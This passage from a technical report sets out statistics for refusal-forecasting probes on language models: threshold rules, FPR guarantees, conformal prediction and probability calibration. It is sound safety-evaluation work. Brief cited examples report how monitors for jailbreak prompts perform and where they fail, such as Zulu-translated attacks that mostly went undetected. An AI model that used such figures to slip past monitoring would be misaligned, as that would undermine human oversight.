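Standardising doesn't change the order of the prompts, so it doesn't change the AUROC or the TPR at any given FPR. It is useful for comparing layers or models and for noticing when scores drift. Standardised scores depend on the reference prompts. Miao and colleagues' neutral prompts were half harmful and half harmless, so their standard deviation includes the distance between the two groups. A reference set of everyday requests would give a smaller standard deviation and therefore larger standardised scores. The developer should therefore compute $m$ and $\sigma_s$ once, on prompts outside the test set, and store them with the direction. Recomputing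 them on each new batch would cancel out any overall rise in the scores, including one caused by a real increase in requests the model will refuse.

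## Choosing a threshold on held-out prompts

The developer uses the threshold-setting set to choose the threshold that turns the projection score into a yes/no forecast. Researchers use several rules for this choice, and different rules can give very different results on the same scores.

### Five rules on one set of scores

An invented example shows how much the rules can differ. Suppose the scores of answered and refused prompts each follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, with means of 0 and 2.5 respectively. The AUROC is then 0.961. Suppose also that the model refuses 2% of all prompts.

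| Rule | Threshold | FPR | TPR | Precision | Cost per 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the two means | 1.25 | 10.6% | 89.4% | 15% | 1,250 |
| Largest Youden's index | 1.25 | 10.6% | 89.4% | 15% | 1,250 |
| FPR budget of 5% | 1.645 | 5.0% | 80.4% | 25% | 880 |
| Minimum expected cost | 1.89 | 3.0% | 73.0% | 33% | 830 |
| FPR budget of 1% | 2.326 | 1.0% | 56.9% | 54% | 960 |
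| Best accuracy | 2.81 | 0.25% | 38.0% | 76% | 1,270 |

Precision is the share of flagged prompts that the model refuses. In the cost column, each false alarm counts as 1 and each missed refusal as 10.

The midpoint rule puts the threshold halfway between the average scores of refused and answered prompts. Latent Guard, the harm monitor by Zhao and colleagues whose similarity score Mishra and colleagues tested, uses this kind of cut-off. It flags a prompt that is at least as similar to the harmful average as to the harmless one. Averages are fairly stable in small samples, so the midpoint is a sensible start with a few dozen prompts per group. But the rule doesn't account for how widely the scores vary. If the answered prompts in the example had a standard deviation of 2, the midpoint would still be 1.25 and would flag 27% of them.

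Youden's rule picks the threshold that maximizes Youden's index, TPR minus FPR. With equal spreads, this is the midpoint, where the two curves cross. The index accounts for unequal spreads, but it weights a percentage point of FPR the same as a percentage point of TPR. If 2% of prompts are refused, an extra point of FPR adds 98 false alarms per 10,000 prompts, while an extra point of TPR catches two more refusals. The index therefore suits comparisons where refusals and answers matter equally as groups, but it gives too many false alarms when refusals are rare. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which studies reasoning errors rather than refusals, uses a Youden threshold alongside a more cautious one, the 99th percentile of scores on error-free samples.

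The best-accuracy rule counts every error equally. At a refusal rate of 2%, it misses 62% of the refusals and reaches an accuracy of 98.5%, barely better than the 98% from never forecasting a refusal. If the threshold-setting set had equal numbers of refused and answered prompts, the same rule would give a threshold of 1.25. The threshold therefore depends on the mixture of prompts, which developers often choose for convenience. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses the threshold with the highest macro-F1 on validation prompts. F1 combines precision and TPR, and macro-F1 averages it over the two classes, so that threshold also depends on the mixture.

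With an FPR budget, the developer decides what share of answered prompts may trigger a false alarm. For a budget of 5%, the threshold is the 95th percentile of the answered prompts' scores. This method needs no refused prompts, which may be scarce, and its result does not depend on the refusal rate. It suits a service with a fixed tolerance for false alarms. It also makes comparisons between scores fair, because any classifier can catch more by flagging more prompts. Mishra and colleagues set each harm monitor's threshold so that it flagged the same number of harmless prompts as the model refused. At that matched rate, a score read at the last template token caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the model refused 32% of them.

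*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) works out how the chance of a false alarm grows when a classifier has several chances to raise one during a single task. If the FPR is 5% per prompt and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a ten-prompt conversation is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If a single alarm interrupts the whole conversation, the developer should set the false-alarm budget per conversation and choose the threshold using the highest score in each one.

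### Deriving the minimum-cost threshold

The remaining rule weighs the two kinds of error by their cost. Let a false alarm cost $c_F$ and a missed refusal $c_M$, and let $p(s)$ be the probability that the model refuses a prompt with score $s$. Flagging such a prompt costs $c_F(1-p(s))$ on average, and leaving it unflagged costs $c_M\,p(s)$. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

$$c_M\,p(s)>c_F\,(1-p(s)).$$

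Let $\pi$ be the share of prompts that the model refuses, and let $f_R(s)$ and $f_A(s)$ be the heights of the refused and answered curves at score $s$. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{p(s)}{1-p(s)}=\frac{f_R(s)}{f_A(s)}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

Substituting this into the inequality gives the rule: flag the prompt when

$$\frac{f_R(s)}{f_A(s)}>\frac{c_F\,(1-\pi)}{c_M\,\pi}.$$

The left side is the likelihood ratio, the number of times more common the score is among refused prompts than among answered ones. If this ratio rises steadily with the score, the rule is equivalent to a single threshold on the score.

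For the two bell curves, the likelihood ratio is $e^{2.5s-3.125}$. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm and the model refuses 2% of prompts, the threshold is where this ratio equals 0.98 / (10 × 0.02) = 4.9, which gives $s$ of about 1.89. A prompt at this threshold has a 1 in 11 chance of refusal, so it is worth flagging some prompts that the model will most likely answer.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to find how many times worse a miss must be than a false alarm for a given threshold to be the best choice. In the example, this ratio is 49 for Youden's index, about 18 for the 5% budget, about 3.3 for the 1% budget, and 1 for best accuracy. A developer who can't estimate the ratio can still check whether the one a threshold implies is plausible. A rough estimate is often good enough. When the true ratio is ten, the expected loss is only 6% above the minimum with the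 5% budget, compared with 50% above it with the midpoint.

The ratio depends heavily on how the service uses the forecast. In an audit, a miss leaves an unwanted refusal undiscovered, so a ratio well above one makes sense. In a system that cuts off replies to save computation, a miss only wastes some computation, so a false alarm is the worse error. If a false alarm there is as bad as ten misses, the threshold rises to 3.73 and the classifier catches only 11% of refusals, so even a score with an AUROC of 0.961 would save little computation.

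The curves for real scores aren't known, so the developer can instead reweight the refused and answered prompts in the threshold-setting set to match their shares in actual use, then calculate the total loss at every candidate threshold. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) takes a related approach, minimising a weighted average of error rates.

### Precision when refusals are rare

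Precision depends on the refusal rate as well as on the classifier:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}}.$$

In the example, the model refuses 200 of 10,000 prompts and answers the other 9,800. The 5% threshold flags 161 of the refused prompts and 490 of the answered ones, so about a quarter of its flags are correct. The 1% threshold flags 114 refused prompts and 98 answered ones, for a precision of 54%. If the model refused 20% of prompts instead of 2%, the 5% threshold would have the same FPR and TPR but a precision of 80%. Precision measured on a test set with equal numbers of refused and answered prompts is therefore a poor guide to precision on a service where refusals are rare.

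### Why a high AUROC can go with a poor operating point

The 1% FPR threshold misses 43% of refusals, even though the AUROC is 0.961. The few highest-scoring answered prompts determine that threshold, but they have little effect on the AUROC. Llorente-Saguer found that the TPR for harm at 1% FPR differed by up to 34 points between models whose AUROCs were all above 0.96.

A detector whose scores do not follow bell curves can do much worse than the example. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of jailbreak prompts, so its positives are attacks and not refusals. One of them, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of harmful and harmless reference prompts at each layer. Its AUROC was 0.942 for one family of attacks on Llama-2, which append a suffix to the request. Two bell curves with equal spreads and that AUROC would give a TPR of about 72% at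 a 5% FPR. The measured TPR was 11%, because the attacks had similar scores and most fell just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold until the FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6% raised the TPR from 11% to 100%. These attacks all contained the same request, which might have explained their similar scores, but a second set with 850 different requests also gave a TPR of 11%.

Gao found a similar mismatch in a probe that predicts refusals by Llama-3.2-3B. Refitting the probe to rank well at FPRs below 10% rather than overall lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. But at the threshold for a 10% budget, the TPR rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the realised FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The experiment was exploratory, and a version tuned for a 5% budget cut the TPR from 72% to 57%, so there is little reason to prefer this way of fitting. The result does show that a probe with a higher AUROC can do worse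 at the chosen threshold.

### How much the threshold varies by chance

A threshold taken from a sample of prompts inherits the sample's accidents. If the developer takes the top 5% of $n$ answered prompts, the realised FPR on new prompts from the same source varies with a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the target. With 200 answered prompts and a 5% target, this is 1.5 percentage points. About 95% of such thresholds have a true FPR between 2.4% and 8.4%. In the example, the TPR then lies anywhere from 70% to 87%, although every developer followed the same rule with the same classifier. Tehabsim and colleagues, who also set thresholds on 200 prompts for a 5% target, treated measured rates of up to about 9% as compatible with chance. For a 1% target, 200 prompts give a standard deviation of 0.7 points, which is nearly as large as the target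 itself.

A threshold that meets the target on the threshold-setting set may therefore miss it on new data. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 samples from two bell curves and chose the lowest threshold in each sample that kept the measured FPR within 5%. About half of these thresholds had a true FPR above 5%, and five-fold cross-validation did no better. *SearchInject* (2026), a study of malicious web pages in search results, reports a threshold that met its 0.5% limit by wrongly flagging 0.498% of the clean items in its threshold-setting data, but warns that this does not guarantee 0.5% on new samples.

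Tong and colleagues remedy this with a higher threshold. Suppose the developer uses the $r$-th largest of $n$ answered scores and flags only prompts that score strictly above it. Its true FPR can exceed $\alpha$ only if fewer than $r$ of the $n$ prompts happened to fall in the top $\alpha$ of all answered prompts. The probability of that is at most

$$\sum_{j=0}^{r-1}\binom{n}{j}\alpha^{j}(1-\alpha)^{n-j}.$$

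The developer picks the largest $r$ that keeps this sum at or below 5%, and can then be 95% confident that the true FPR is no higher than the target.

Even the highest score in the sample ($r=1$) qualifies only if $(1-\alpha)^n\le 0.05$, which requires at least 29 answered prompts for a 10% target, 59 for 5%, and 299 for 1%. Tong and colleagues print 45 for the 10% target, apparently because they swapped two of their examples. Gao applied the rule to a probe that predicts when a web-browsing agent will fail a task. With only 23 independent negatives, no threshold qualified even for a 10% target, so the monitor raised no alarms. Gao reports this as an abstention because an FPR of zero would otherwise look like a success.

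The extra confidence means catching fewer refusals. In the bell-curve example, the exact 1% threshold catches 57% of refusals. A threshold that meets the 1% target with 95% confidence typically catches 37% when set using 299 answered prompts, 46% with 1,000 and 54% with 10,000.

The same arithmetic applies when a developer checks a finished threshold on the test set. Claiming an FPR of at most 1% with 95% confidence requires 299 answered test prompts with no false alarms, or 473 with one. A classifier with a true FPR of 0.5% would produce no false alarms on 299 answered prompts only 22% of the time, so the test set should be much larger than the minimum.

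### The conformal quantile rule

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that give error guarantees without assuming any particular shape for the score distribution. Applied to a threshold, it slightly corrects the ordinary quantile. Sort the scores of the $n$ answered prompts from lowest to highest, and take as the threshold the score in position

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 200 prompts and a 5% target, $k$ is 191, so the threshold is the tenth-largest score.

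The guarantee assumes that a new answered prompt comes from the same source as the other 200. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking. The classifier flags the prompt only if its score is in the top ten places, which has a probability of 10/201, or 4.98%. With the ordinary quantile, the threshold would be the score in position 190, and the probability would rise to 11/201, or 5.5%. For a 1% target, the correction needs at least 99 answered prompts, because with fewer, $k$ exceeds $n$.

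The guarantee holds on average over the threshold-setting sets the developer might have drawn. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out that the error rate for any one set will differ from the target, and *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) derives how it varies. Here the error rate is the FPR, and its realised value follows a beta distribution with parameters $n+1-k$ and $k$. For 200 prompts, this gives the 2.4% to 8.4% range mentioned above. The conformal rule therefore suits a developer who sets many thresholds and wants the right FPR on average. A developer who will deploy one threshold and must not exceed the target needs the stricter rule of Tong and colleagues.

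The *Gentle Introduction* says about 1,000 examples are enough for most purposes. That works well for a 5% target, where the actual rate has a standard deviation of 0.7 points. For a 1% target, 1,000 answered prompts give a 95% range of roughly 0.5% to 1.7%, so a developer who needs the rate to stay close to 1% should collect several thousand.

All of this assumes that the new answered prompts come from the same source as the old ones. The conformal rule requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new prompts together would not change their joint distribution. Tong and colleagues' rule also requires the prompts to be independent. Paraphrases of one request are not independent, so a threshold-setting set full of near-duplicates contains less information than the same number of independent prompts. A set of everyday instructions, however large, can't guarantee the FPR on borderline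 requests. Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds set on curated prompts usually exceeded their FPR target on real users' prompts.

### Two published refusal probes

Gao's refusal probe is a good test of the stricter rule. It takes the mean of the activations at layer 12 of Llama-3.2-3B, computed before the first token of the reply, and predicts whether the model will refuse. The threshold-setting set contained 372 answered requests. For a 5% budget the rule of Tong and colleagues selected the 12th-largest score, and for a 10% budget the 28th-largest:

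| FPR budget | Upper bound on FPR, 95% confidence | Realised FPR on test requests | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.85% | 1.8% | 71.9% |
| 10% | 9.87% | 8.7% | 77.8% |

Both thresholds kept the FPR within budget. A threshold at the 12th-largest score has an expected FPR of 12/373, or 3.2%, so the realised 1.8% is partly luck. Without the correction for sampling error, the 10% threshold caught 81.3% of refusals but flagged 11.4% of answered requests. The correction therefore lowered the TPR by 3.5 points but kept the FPR from exceeding 10%.

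This probe also separates refusals better at low FPRs than the bell-curve example would suggest. Two bell curves with the same AUROC, 0.934, would give a TPR of about 52% at an FPR of 1.8%, but the probe's measured TPR was 71.9%. Moving to the looser threshold more than quadrupled the false alarms and added only six points of TPR. The remaining 22% of refusals score below the top 9% of answered requests, so a somewhat lower threshold would not recover many of them. Gao had required a TPR of 80% at both budgets, and the probe did not reach it at either. If a service refused 2% of its prompts and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be about 45% at the 5% threshold and about 15% at the 10% threshold.

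The evidence has two weaknesses. Gao had seen results on these data before running the analysis. Also, 207 of the 969 distinct test requests had appeared in the training data, 52 of them in the part used to set the threshold. On the other 762 requests, the 5% threshold had an FPR of 1.8% and a TPR of 70.7%, so the overlap made little difference.

In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) set a threshold on their probe's confidence. The probe assigns a probability to each outcome, and the system uses its forecast only if the higher probability reaches the threshold. Otherwise, the model generates its reply as usual. The threshold is the lowest value at which at least 90% of the forecasts on validation data matched what the model did. In one experiment, Ashok and May instructed a model to refuse malicious requests and gave it prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection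 of malicious and benign prompts. The probe was confident enough to forecast the outcome for 83% of the prompts, and over 90% of those forecasts were right.

The option to defer to the model is useful, but the rule has two flaws. Ashok and May present it as conformal prediction and quote the conformal guarantee, which applies to a fixed quantile of the scores. However, they choose the lowest cut-off that worked on the validation data, and the guarantee does not cover that choice. The 90% requirement also pools forecasts of refusal with forecasts of an answer. In the bell-curve example, forecasting the likelier outcome for every prompt is right 98.5% of the time, so the lowest cut-off would pass while the probe missed 62% of refusals. Requiring 90% agreement separately for each outcome would fix this, but in the example refusal forecasts reach 90% precision only at a threshold of about 3.3,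 where they catch 21% of refusals.

### What to report

A report should give the threshold's value, the rule that produced it, and, if the score is standardised, the reference mean and standard deviation. It should also give the source and number of the answered prompts used to set the threshold, and say whether a score equal to the threshold is flagged. The error rates should come from the test set, each with the number of prompts and an interval.

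For example, a developer might set a threshold for a 1% FPR on 1,000 answered prompts and test it on 2,040 new prompts from the same service. Suppose the model answers 2,000 of the new prompts and refuses 40. If the classifier flags 26 of the answered prompts, the realised FPR is 1.3% (95% interval 0.9% to 1.9%). If it flags 23 of the refused prompts, the TPR is 58% (95% interval 41% to 73%). When the model seldom refuses, a random sample contains few refusals, so the TPR is usually less certain than the FPR. Adding refused prompts from another collection narrows the interval but may change the TPR, because those prompts may be easier or harder to recognise. The developer should therefore report results on the added prompts separately and calculate precision from the service's own refusal rate.

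Results also need a breakdown by prompt category, since an average can hide large differences. When Tehabsim and colleagues ran MTK on Llama-2 with a threshold for a 5% FPR, the TPR averaged 57% across 12 families of attacks but ranged from 3% for requests translated into Zulu to 96% for jailbreaks collected from the internet. False alarms can also vary by category. In Gao's test of agents that encounter malicious instructions, a text-based monitor had an overall FPR of 2.7%, but its only false alarms were in tasks that used Slack, where the rate was 14%. For a refusal forecast, useful categories include everyday requests, harmless requests that sound dangerous, harmful requests, and questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Small categories need intervals too, because 50 answered prompts without a false alarm are still compatible with an FPR of nearly 6%.

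## Turning the projection into a probability of refusal

A threshold produces a yes/no forecast, but estimating a service's refusal rate or picking out doubtful prompts requires a probability, which the projection score doesn't give directly. In the bell-curve example, a prompt with a score of 2.326 has about a 94% chance of being refused if the model refuses half of all prompts, and about a 23% chance if it refuses 2%. The chance isn't 99% just because the score is higher than those of 99% of answered prompts.

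A classifier can have a high AUROC and still give badly wrong probabilities, because AUROC depends only on how the classifier ranks the prompts. If we start with the correct probabilities in the example and square the odds of each one, the 94% forecast becomes 99.5%, although the model still refuses only 94% of the prompts with that score. The ranking doesn't change, so the AUROC is still 0.961, as it would be after any strictly increasing transformation.

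### How the base rate enters

The 94% and the 23% both follow from Bayes' rule, which also gave the minimum-cost threshold. With the example's likelihood ratio, $e^{2.5s-3.125}$, its logarithmic form is

$$\ln\frac{p(s)}{1-p(s)}=\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}+2.5s-3.125,$$

where $\pi$ is the base rate, the share of all prompts that the model refuses. At a score of 2.326, the last two terms add up to 2.69, so the score is $e^{2.69}$ = 14.7 times as common among refused prompts as among answered ones. With a base rate of 50%, the first term is zero and the odds of refusal are 14.7 to 1, or 94%. With a base rate of 2%, the odds before considering the score are 1 to 49, so the odds at this score are 14.7/49 = 0.30, or 23%.

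Only the first term contains the base rate. To move probabilities from one base rate to another, the developer therefore adds the same amount to every log-odds:

$$\text{new log-odds}=\text{old log-odds}+\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{1-\pi_{\text{new}}}-\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{1-\pi_{\text{old}}}.$$

Probes fitted on equal numbers of refused and answered prompts usually need a base-rate correction before anyone uses their probabilities on a real service. If the service refuses 2% of prompts, the correction subtracts 3.89 from the predicted log-odds, whatever the score.

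The correction assumes that scores for refused prompts have the same distribution on the service as in the collection, and that the same holds for answered prompts. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) treats this as one possible explanation of wrong probabilities, to be tested against others. Such testing makes sense for refusals too, because borderline requests may make up a different share of refused prompts on the service than in the collection.

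The new base rate has to come from the target model because refusal rates vary widely between models. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave many models the same biology prompts, and individual models refused between 0.6% and 94.9% of them. A modest sample still leaves the base rate quite uncertain. If a model refuses 20 of 1,000 random prompts from a service, the 95% interval for its base rate is about 1.2% to 3.1%, so the corrected probability at a score of 2.326 could be anywhere from 15% to 32%.

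A developer who can't estimate the base rate could report how unusual the score is among answered prompts. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) does this for classifiers in general, with a released score tied to the logarithm of the false positive rate (FPR). Such a score means the same thing at any base rate, but it is not a probability of refusal. A threshold of 2.326 gives a 1% FPR, for example, but the probability that a prompt with that score will be refused still depends on the base rate.

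### Three ways to fit the curve

With real scores, the developer doesn't know the two bell curves and has to use labelled prompts to estimate the curve that converts a score into a probability. These prompts must be different from the ones used to find the direction, or the probabilities will be too extreme. A logistic regression on activations also needs separate prompts for this step, even though its output already lies between 0 and 1. The prompts used to set the threshold can also be used to fit the probability curve, provided they include refused prompts, because a strictly increasing curve doesn't change which prompts exceed a given quantile.

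**Platt scaling** is a logistic regression with the projection score as its only input:

$$P(\text{refusal}\mid s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}.$$

In the bell-curve example this is exactly the right shape, with $a$ = 2.5 and $b$ equal to the log-odds of the base rate minus 3.125. *Labels in Extremes* (2024) recommends the method when data are scarce, because it has only two parameters. With 100 refused and 100 answered prompts, the estimate at a score of 2.326 would usually fall between 86% and 97%, around the true 94%. After a correction to a 2% base rate, the same error gives a wider range, about 11% to 42% around a true value of 23%.

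If the scores separate the two groups perfectly, the best-fitting slope is infinite and every forecast is 0 or 1. Platt's original method avoids this by replacing the labels 1 and 0 with less extreme targets. As *Probability Calibration Trees* (2018) describes, the target is $(N_++1)/(N_++2)$ for refused prompts and $1/(N_-+2)$ for answered prompts, where $N_+$ and $N_-$ are the numbers of refused and answered prompts.

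The logistic shape is also the method's main weakness. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) warns that this shape can push probabilities away from the centre, and shows a case where Platt scaling made some regions worse. Suppose the answered prompts in the example had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, with a base rate of 50%. This wider spread would put many answered prompts among the highest scores, so the true probability of refusal would rise to 85% at a score of 3.3 and then fall to 67% at 5. A logistic curve could not fit that fall because it keeps rising with the score.

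**Isotonic regression** assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. Its algorithm, pool adjacent violators, sorts the prompts from lowest to highest score and gives each a probability of 1 if the model refused it and 0 if not. Wherever a probability is higher than the next one, the algorithm replaces both with their average. It repeats this until the probabilities never fall, which makes the fitted probability a step function of the score.

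**Binning** divides the scores into intervals and uses the observed refusal rate in each as the probability of refusal. The relationship between score and probability can take any shape, including one that rises and then falls, but every interval needs enough prompts. With 20 prompts in an interval and a true refusal rate of 30%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points.

The ten invented prompts from the first section show how the three methods differ. Platt scaling uses the softened labels, and binning uses two groups of five, which produced the forecasts of 0.6 and 0.2 in the original table.

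| Prompt | Score | Refused? | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | yes | 0.81 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 5.4 | yes | 0.73 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 4.8 | yes | 0.64 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 4.2 | no | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 3.5 | no | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 3.0 | yes | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 2.4 | no | 0.25 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 1.7 | no | 0.17 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 1.1 | no | 0.12 | 0 | 0.2 |
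| 10 | 0.4 | no | 0.08 | 0 | 0.2 |

Isotonic regression pooled prompts 4 to 6 because the model refused the one with the lowest score of the three and answered the other two. It also assigned some prompts a refusal probability of exactly 0 or 1, which is its typical failure in small samples. Four answered prompts are too few to rule out refusals at low scores. Platt scaling is the safer start with a few hundred prompts. With several thousand, including several hundred refusals, isotonic regression or binning can correct a curve that is visibly not logistic.

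Platt scaling should take the projection score or a log-odds as its input, not a probability. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) proves that the usual version, which takes probabilities, can't correct even a perfect model fitted to data with the wrong base rate. For example, suppose a model's probabilities are correct at a 50% base rate and must be adjusted for a 2% base rate. A forecast of 50% should become 2%, and a forecast of 94% should become 23%. The logistic curve through those two points turns a forecast of 99.9% into 31%, when the right answer is 95%.

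### Checking the probabilities

A reliability diagram is the usual way to show how well probabilities are calibrated. The developer groups test prompts by forecast, then plots each group's average forecast on the horizontal axis and its observed refusal rate on the vertical axis. Points near the diagonal indicate good calibration, while points below it mean that the forecasts were too high. The diagram should also show how many prompts each group contains, since a refusal rate based on five prompts can be far from the true rate.

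Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average distance between forecast and observed rate, with each group weighted by its share of the prompts. In this invented test of 100 prompts, the forecasts take only three values:

| Forecast | Prompts | Refused | Observed rate | Gap | Contribution to ECE | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
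| 0.6 | 20 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 24 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 5.1 |
| Total | 100 | 44 | 0.44 | | 0.06 | 13.8 |

The ECE is 0.06, but putting all forecasts above 0.5 in one bin lowers it to zero without changing any forecast. The 50 prompts in that bin have an average forecast of 0.78, and the model refused 39 of them, which is also 0.78. The forecasts at 0.6 were too low and those at 0.9 were too high, so their errors cancel in the average.

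Using more bins to compute the expected calibration error (ECE) reveals more errors but also adds noise. If perfectly calibrated forecasts were spread evenly between 0 and 1, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.07 with 200 test prompts in ten equal bins, and about 0.02 with 2,000 prompts. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of prompts and how they were binned.

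The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the forecast $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2.$$

Each of the 15 refusals with a forecast of 0.6 adds 0.4² = 0.16, and each of the five answers adds 0.6² = 0.36, for 4.2 in total. The score for the whole table is 13.8/100 = 0.138. Replacing each forecast with the observed rate in its group would lower it to 0.1305, so wrong probabilities account for only 0.0075. The rest comes from the mix of refusals and answers within the three groups.

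A forecaster who gave every prompt the base rate of 0.44 would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.246. For this reason, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which studies language models used as judges, uses the Brier score and log loss as its main measures. Log loss is the average of $-\ln$ of the probability forecast for the actual outcome, so a single refusal forecast at probability zero makes it infinite. *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication* (2026) avoids that by keeping every probability at least 10⁻¹² from 0 and 1.

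Brier scores look small whenever refusals are rare. At a 2% base rate, always forecasting 2% scores 0.0196, and the exact probabilities in the bell-curve example score about 0.012. It helps to report the improvement over the constant forecast, which is about 39% here. A large drop in ECE may also come with little improvement in the forecasts. *Gate AI* (2026), a developer's evaluation of the detector in its own security product, reports that isotonic regression cut the ECE from 0.0081 to 0.0016 but the Brier score only from 0.0158 to 0.0153.

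### Forecasting a refusal rate

So far we have treated refusal as a fixed outcome, but a model may refuse a prompt in some sampled replies and not in others, so one reply is not enough to estimate the prompt's refusal rate. How much the replies vary depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks a token other than the most likely one. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that, in models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, the label from a single reply matched the label from several replies 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1.

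Statisticians usually see only one outcome per case, such as whether a borrower defaults on a loan. *Credit scoring using neural networks and SURE posterior probability calibration* (2021) points out that Platt scaling fits yes/no labels because the true probability is not observed. A developer can give a language model the same prompt many times and estimate the probability of refusal from how often it refuses.

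If the model refuses in $k$ of $n$ replies, the prompt contributes

$$k\ln p+(n-k)\ln(1-p)$$

to the log-likelihood that Platt scaling maximises. In most software, this means entering the prompt once as refused with weight $k$ and once as answered with weight $n-k$. Single replies aim at the same curve, with more noise per prompt. When the number of replies is limited, it is better to fit the curve on more prompts than on more replies per prompt, because extra replies to one prompt say nothing about other prompts with the same score.

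Repeated replies matter more for testing. If the true refusal rate is $q$ and the forecast is $p$, the expected squared error against a single reply is

$$(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The first term is the forecaster's error and the second is the model's own randomness. Suppose one model refuses each prompt half the time, while another always refuses half of the prompts and never refuses the rest. A forecast of 0.5 for every prompt is well calibrated for both models and has a Brier score of 0.25 against single replies. It is the best possible forecast for the first model but doesn't distinguish the prompts the second model refuses from the rest, and single-reply labels can't show which case applies.

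Two replies per prompt are enough to separate the terms on average. Two replies disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$, so half the share of prompts with disagreeing replies estimates the average randomness. Subtracting it from the single-reply Brier score leaves the forecaster's own error. With $n$ replies, the developer can compare the forecast with $k/n$ directly, then subtract

$$\frac{k(n-k)}{n^2(n-1)}$$

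to remove the sampling noise in $k/n$. For a prompt with two refusals in eight replies and a forecast of 0.5, the squared difference is 0.0625, the correction is 0.027, and the estimated squared error is 0.036. Single prompts can give negative values, so only the average is meaningful.

The distinction also affects users. A 23% forecast may describe prompts that the model refuses about a quarter of the time, so that asking again will probably work, or a group of prompts of which the model always refuses 23%, so that asking those again is pointless. *The Instability of Safety* advises at least three replies per prompt, which is reasonable for a majority label, but an estimate of the refusal rate from three replies can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

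The refusal rate can be estimated without sampling by adding up the probabilities that the model assigns to a list of stock refusal phrases, as *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) does. At temperature 1, this sum would equal the refusal rate if every refusal began with exactly one listed phrase and no answer began with one, but real replies don't meet these conditions. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used the log-probability of "I can't" in Llama-3.2-3B, where about 88% of refusals begin that way. This log-probability had an AUROC of only 0.764 for refusal on a balanced sample, well below what the activation probes in earlier sections achieved on their own test sets.

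### Measured probability calibration

Little has been published on the probability calibration of refusal probes. There seems to be no published ECE or Brier score for a probe that forecasts actual refusals before the reply begins. Studies report AUROC or accuracy instead. For example, *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) trained a logistic probe on 5,234 replies, 52% of them refusals, and reports a test accuracy of 89%. The probe reads the activation at the end of the model's reasoning, so it doesn't forecast refusals before generation begins, and its accuracy doesn't show whether its probabilities are right. Ashok and May found that over 90% of the forecasts above their confidence threshold were correct, but this checks only the high-confidence forecasts.

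The closest match measures harm. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RISA*, built a system that corrects wrong refusals and unsafe answers in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Part of it is a logistic regression on the last prompt token's activation at the final layer, which estimates whether the model *should* refuse. They fitted it on 1,188 prompts, fitted Platt scaling on another 175, and tested the result on 800, of which 500 were harmful and 300 were harmless but sounded risky:

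| Model | AUROC for harm | Brier score for harm | ECE for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

A constant forecast would have a Brier score of 0.23 on this test set, so these are good probabilities of harm, but they would be poor probabilities of refusal. Harmful prompts made up 62.5% of the 800 test prompts. Before any correction, Llama-3.2-3B refused about 63% of the harmful prompts and 4% of the harmless ones, or 41% overall. A forecast whose average matched the share of harmful prompts would overstate the refusal rate by about 22 percentage points, so its ECE for refusal would be at least 0.22.

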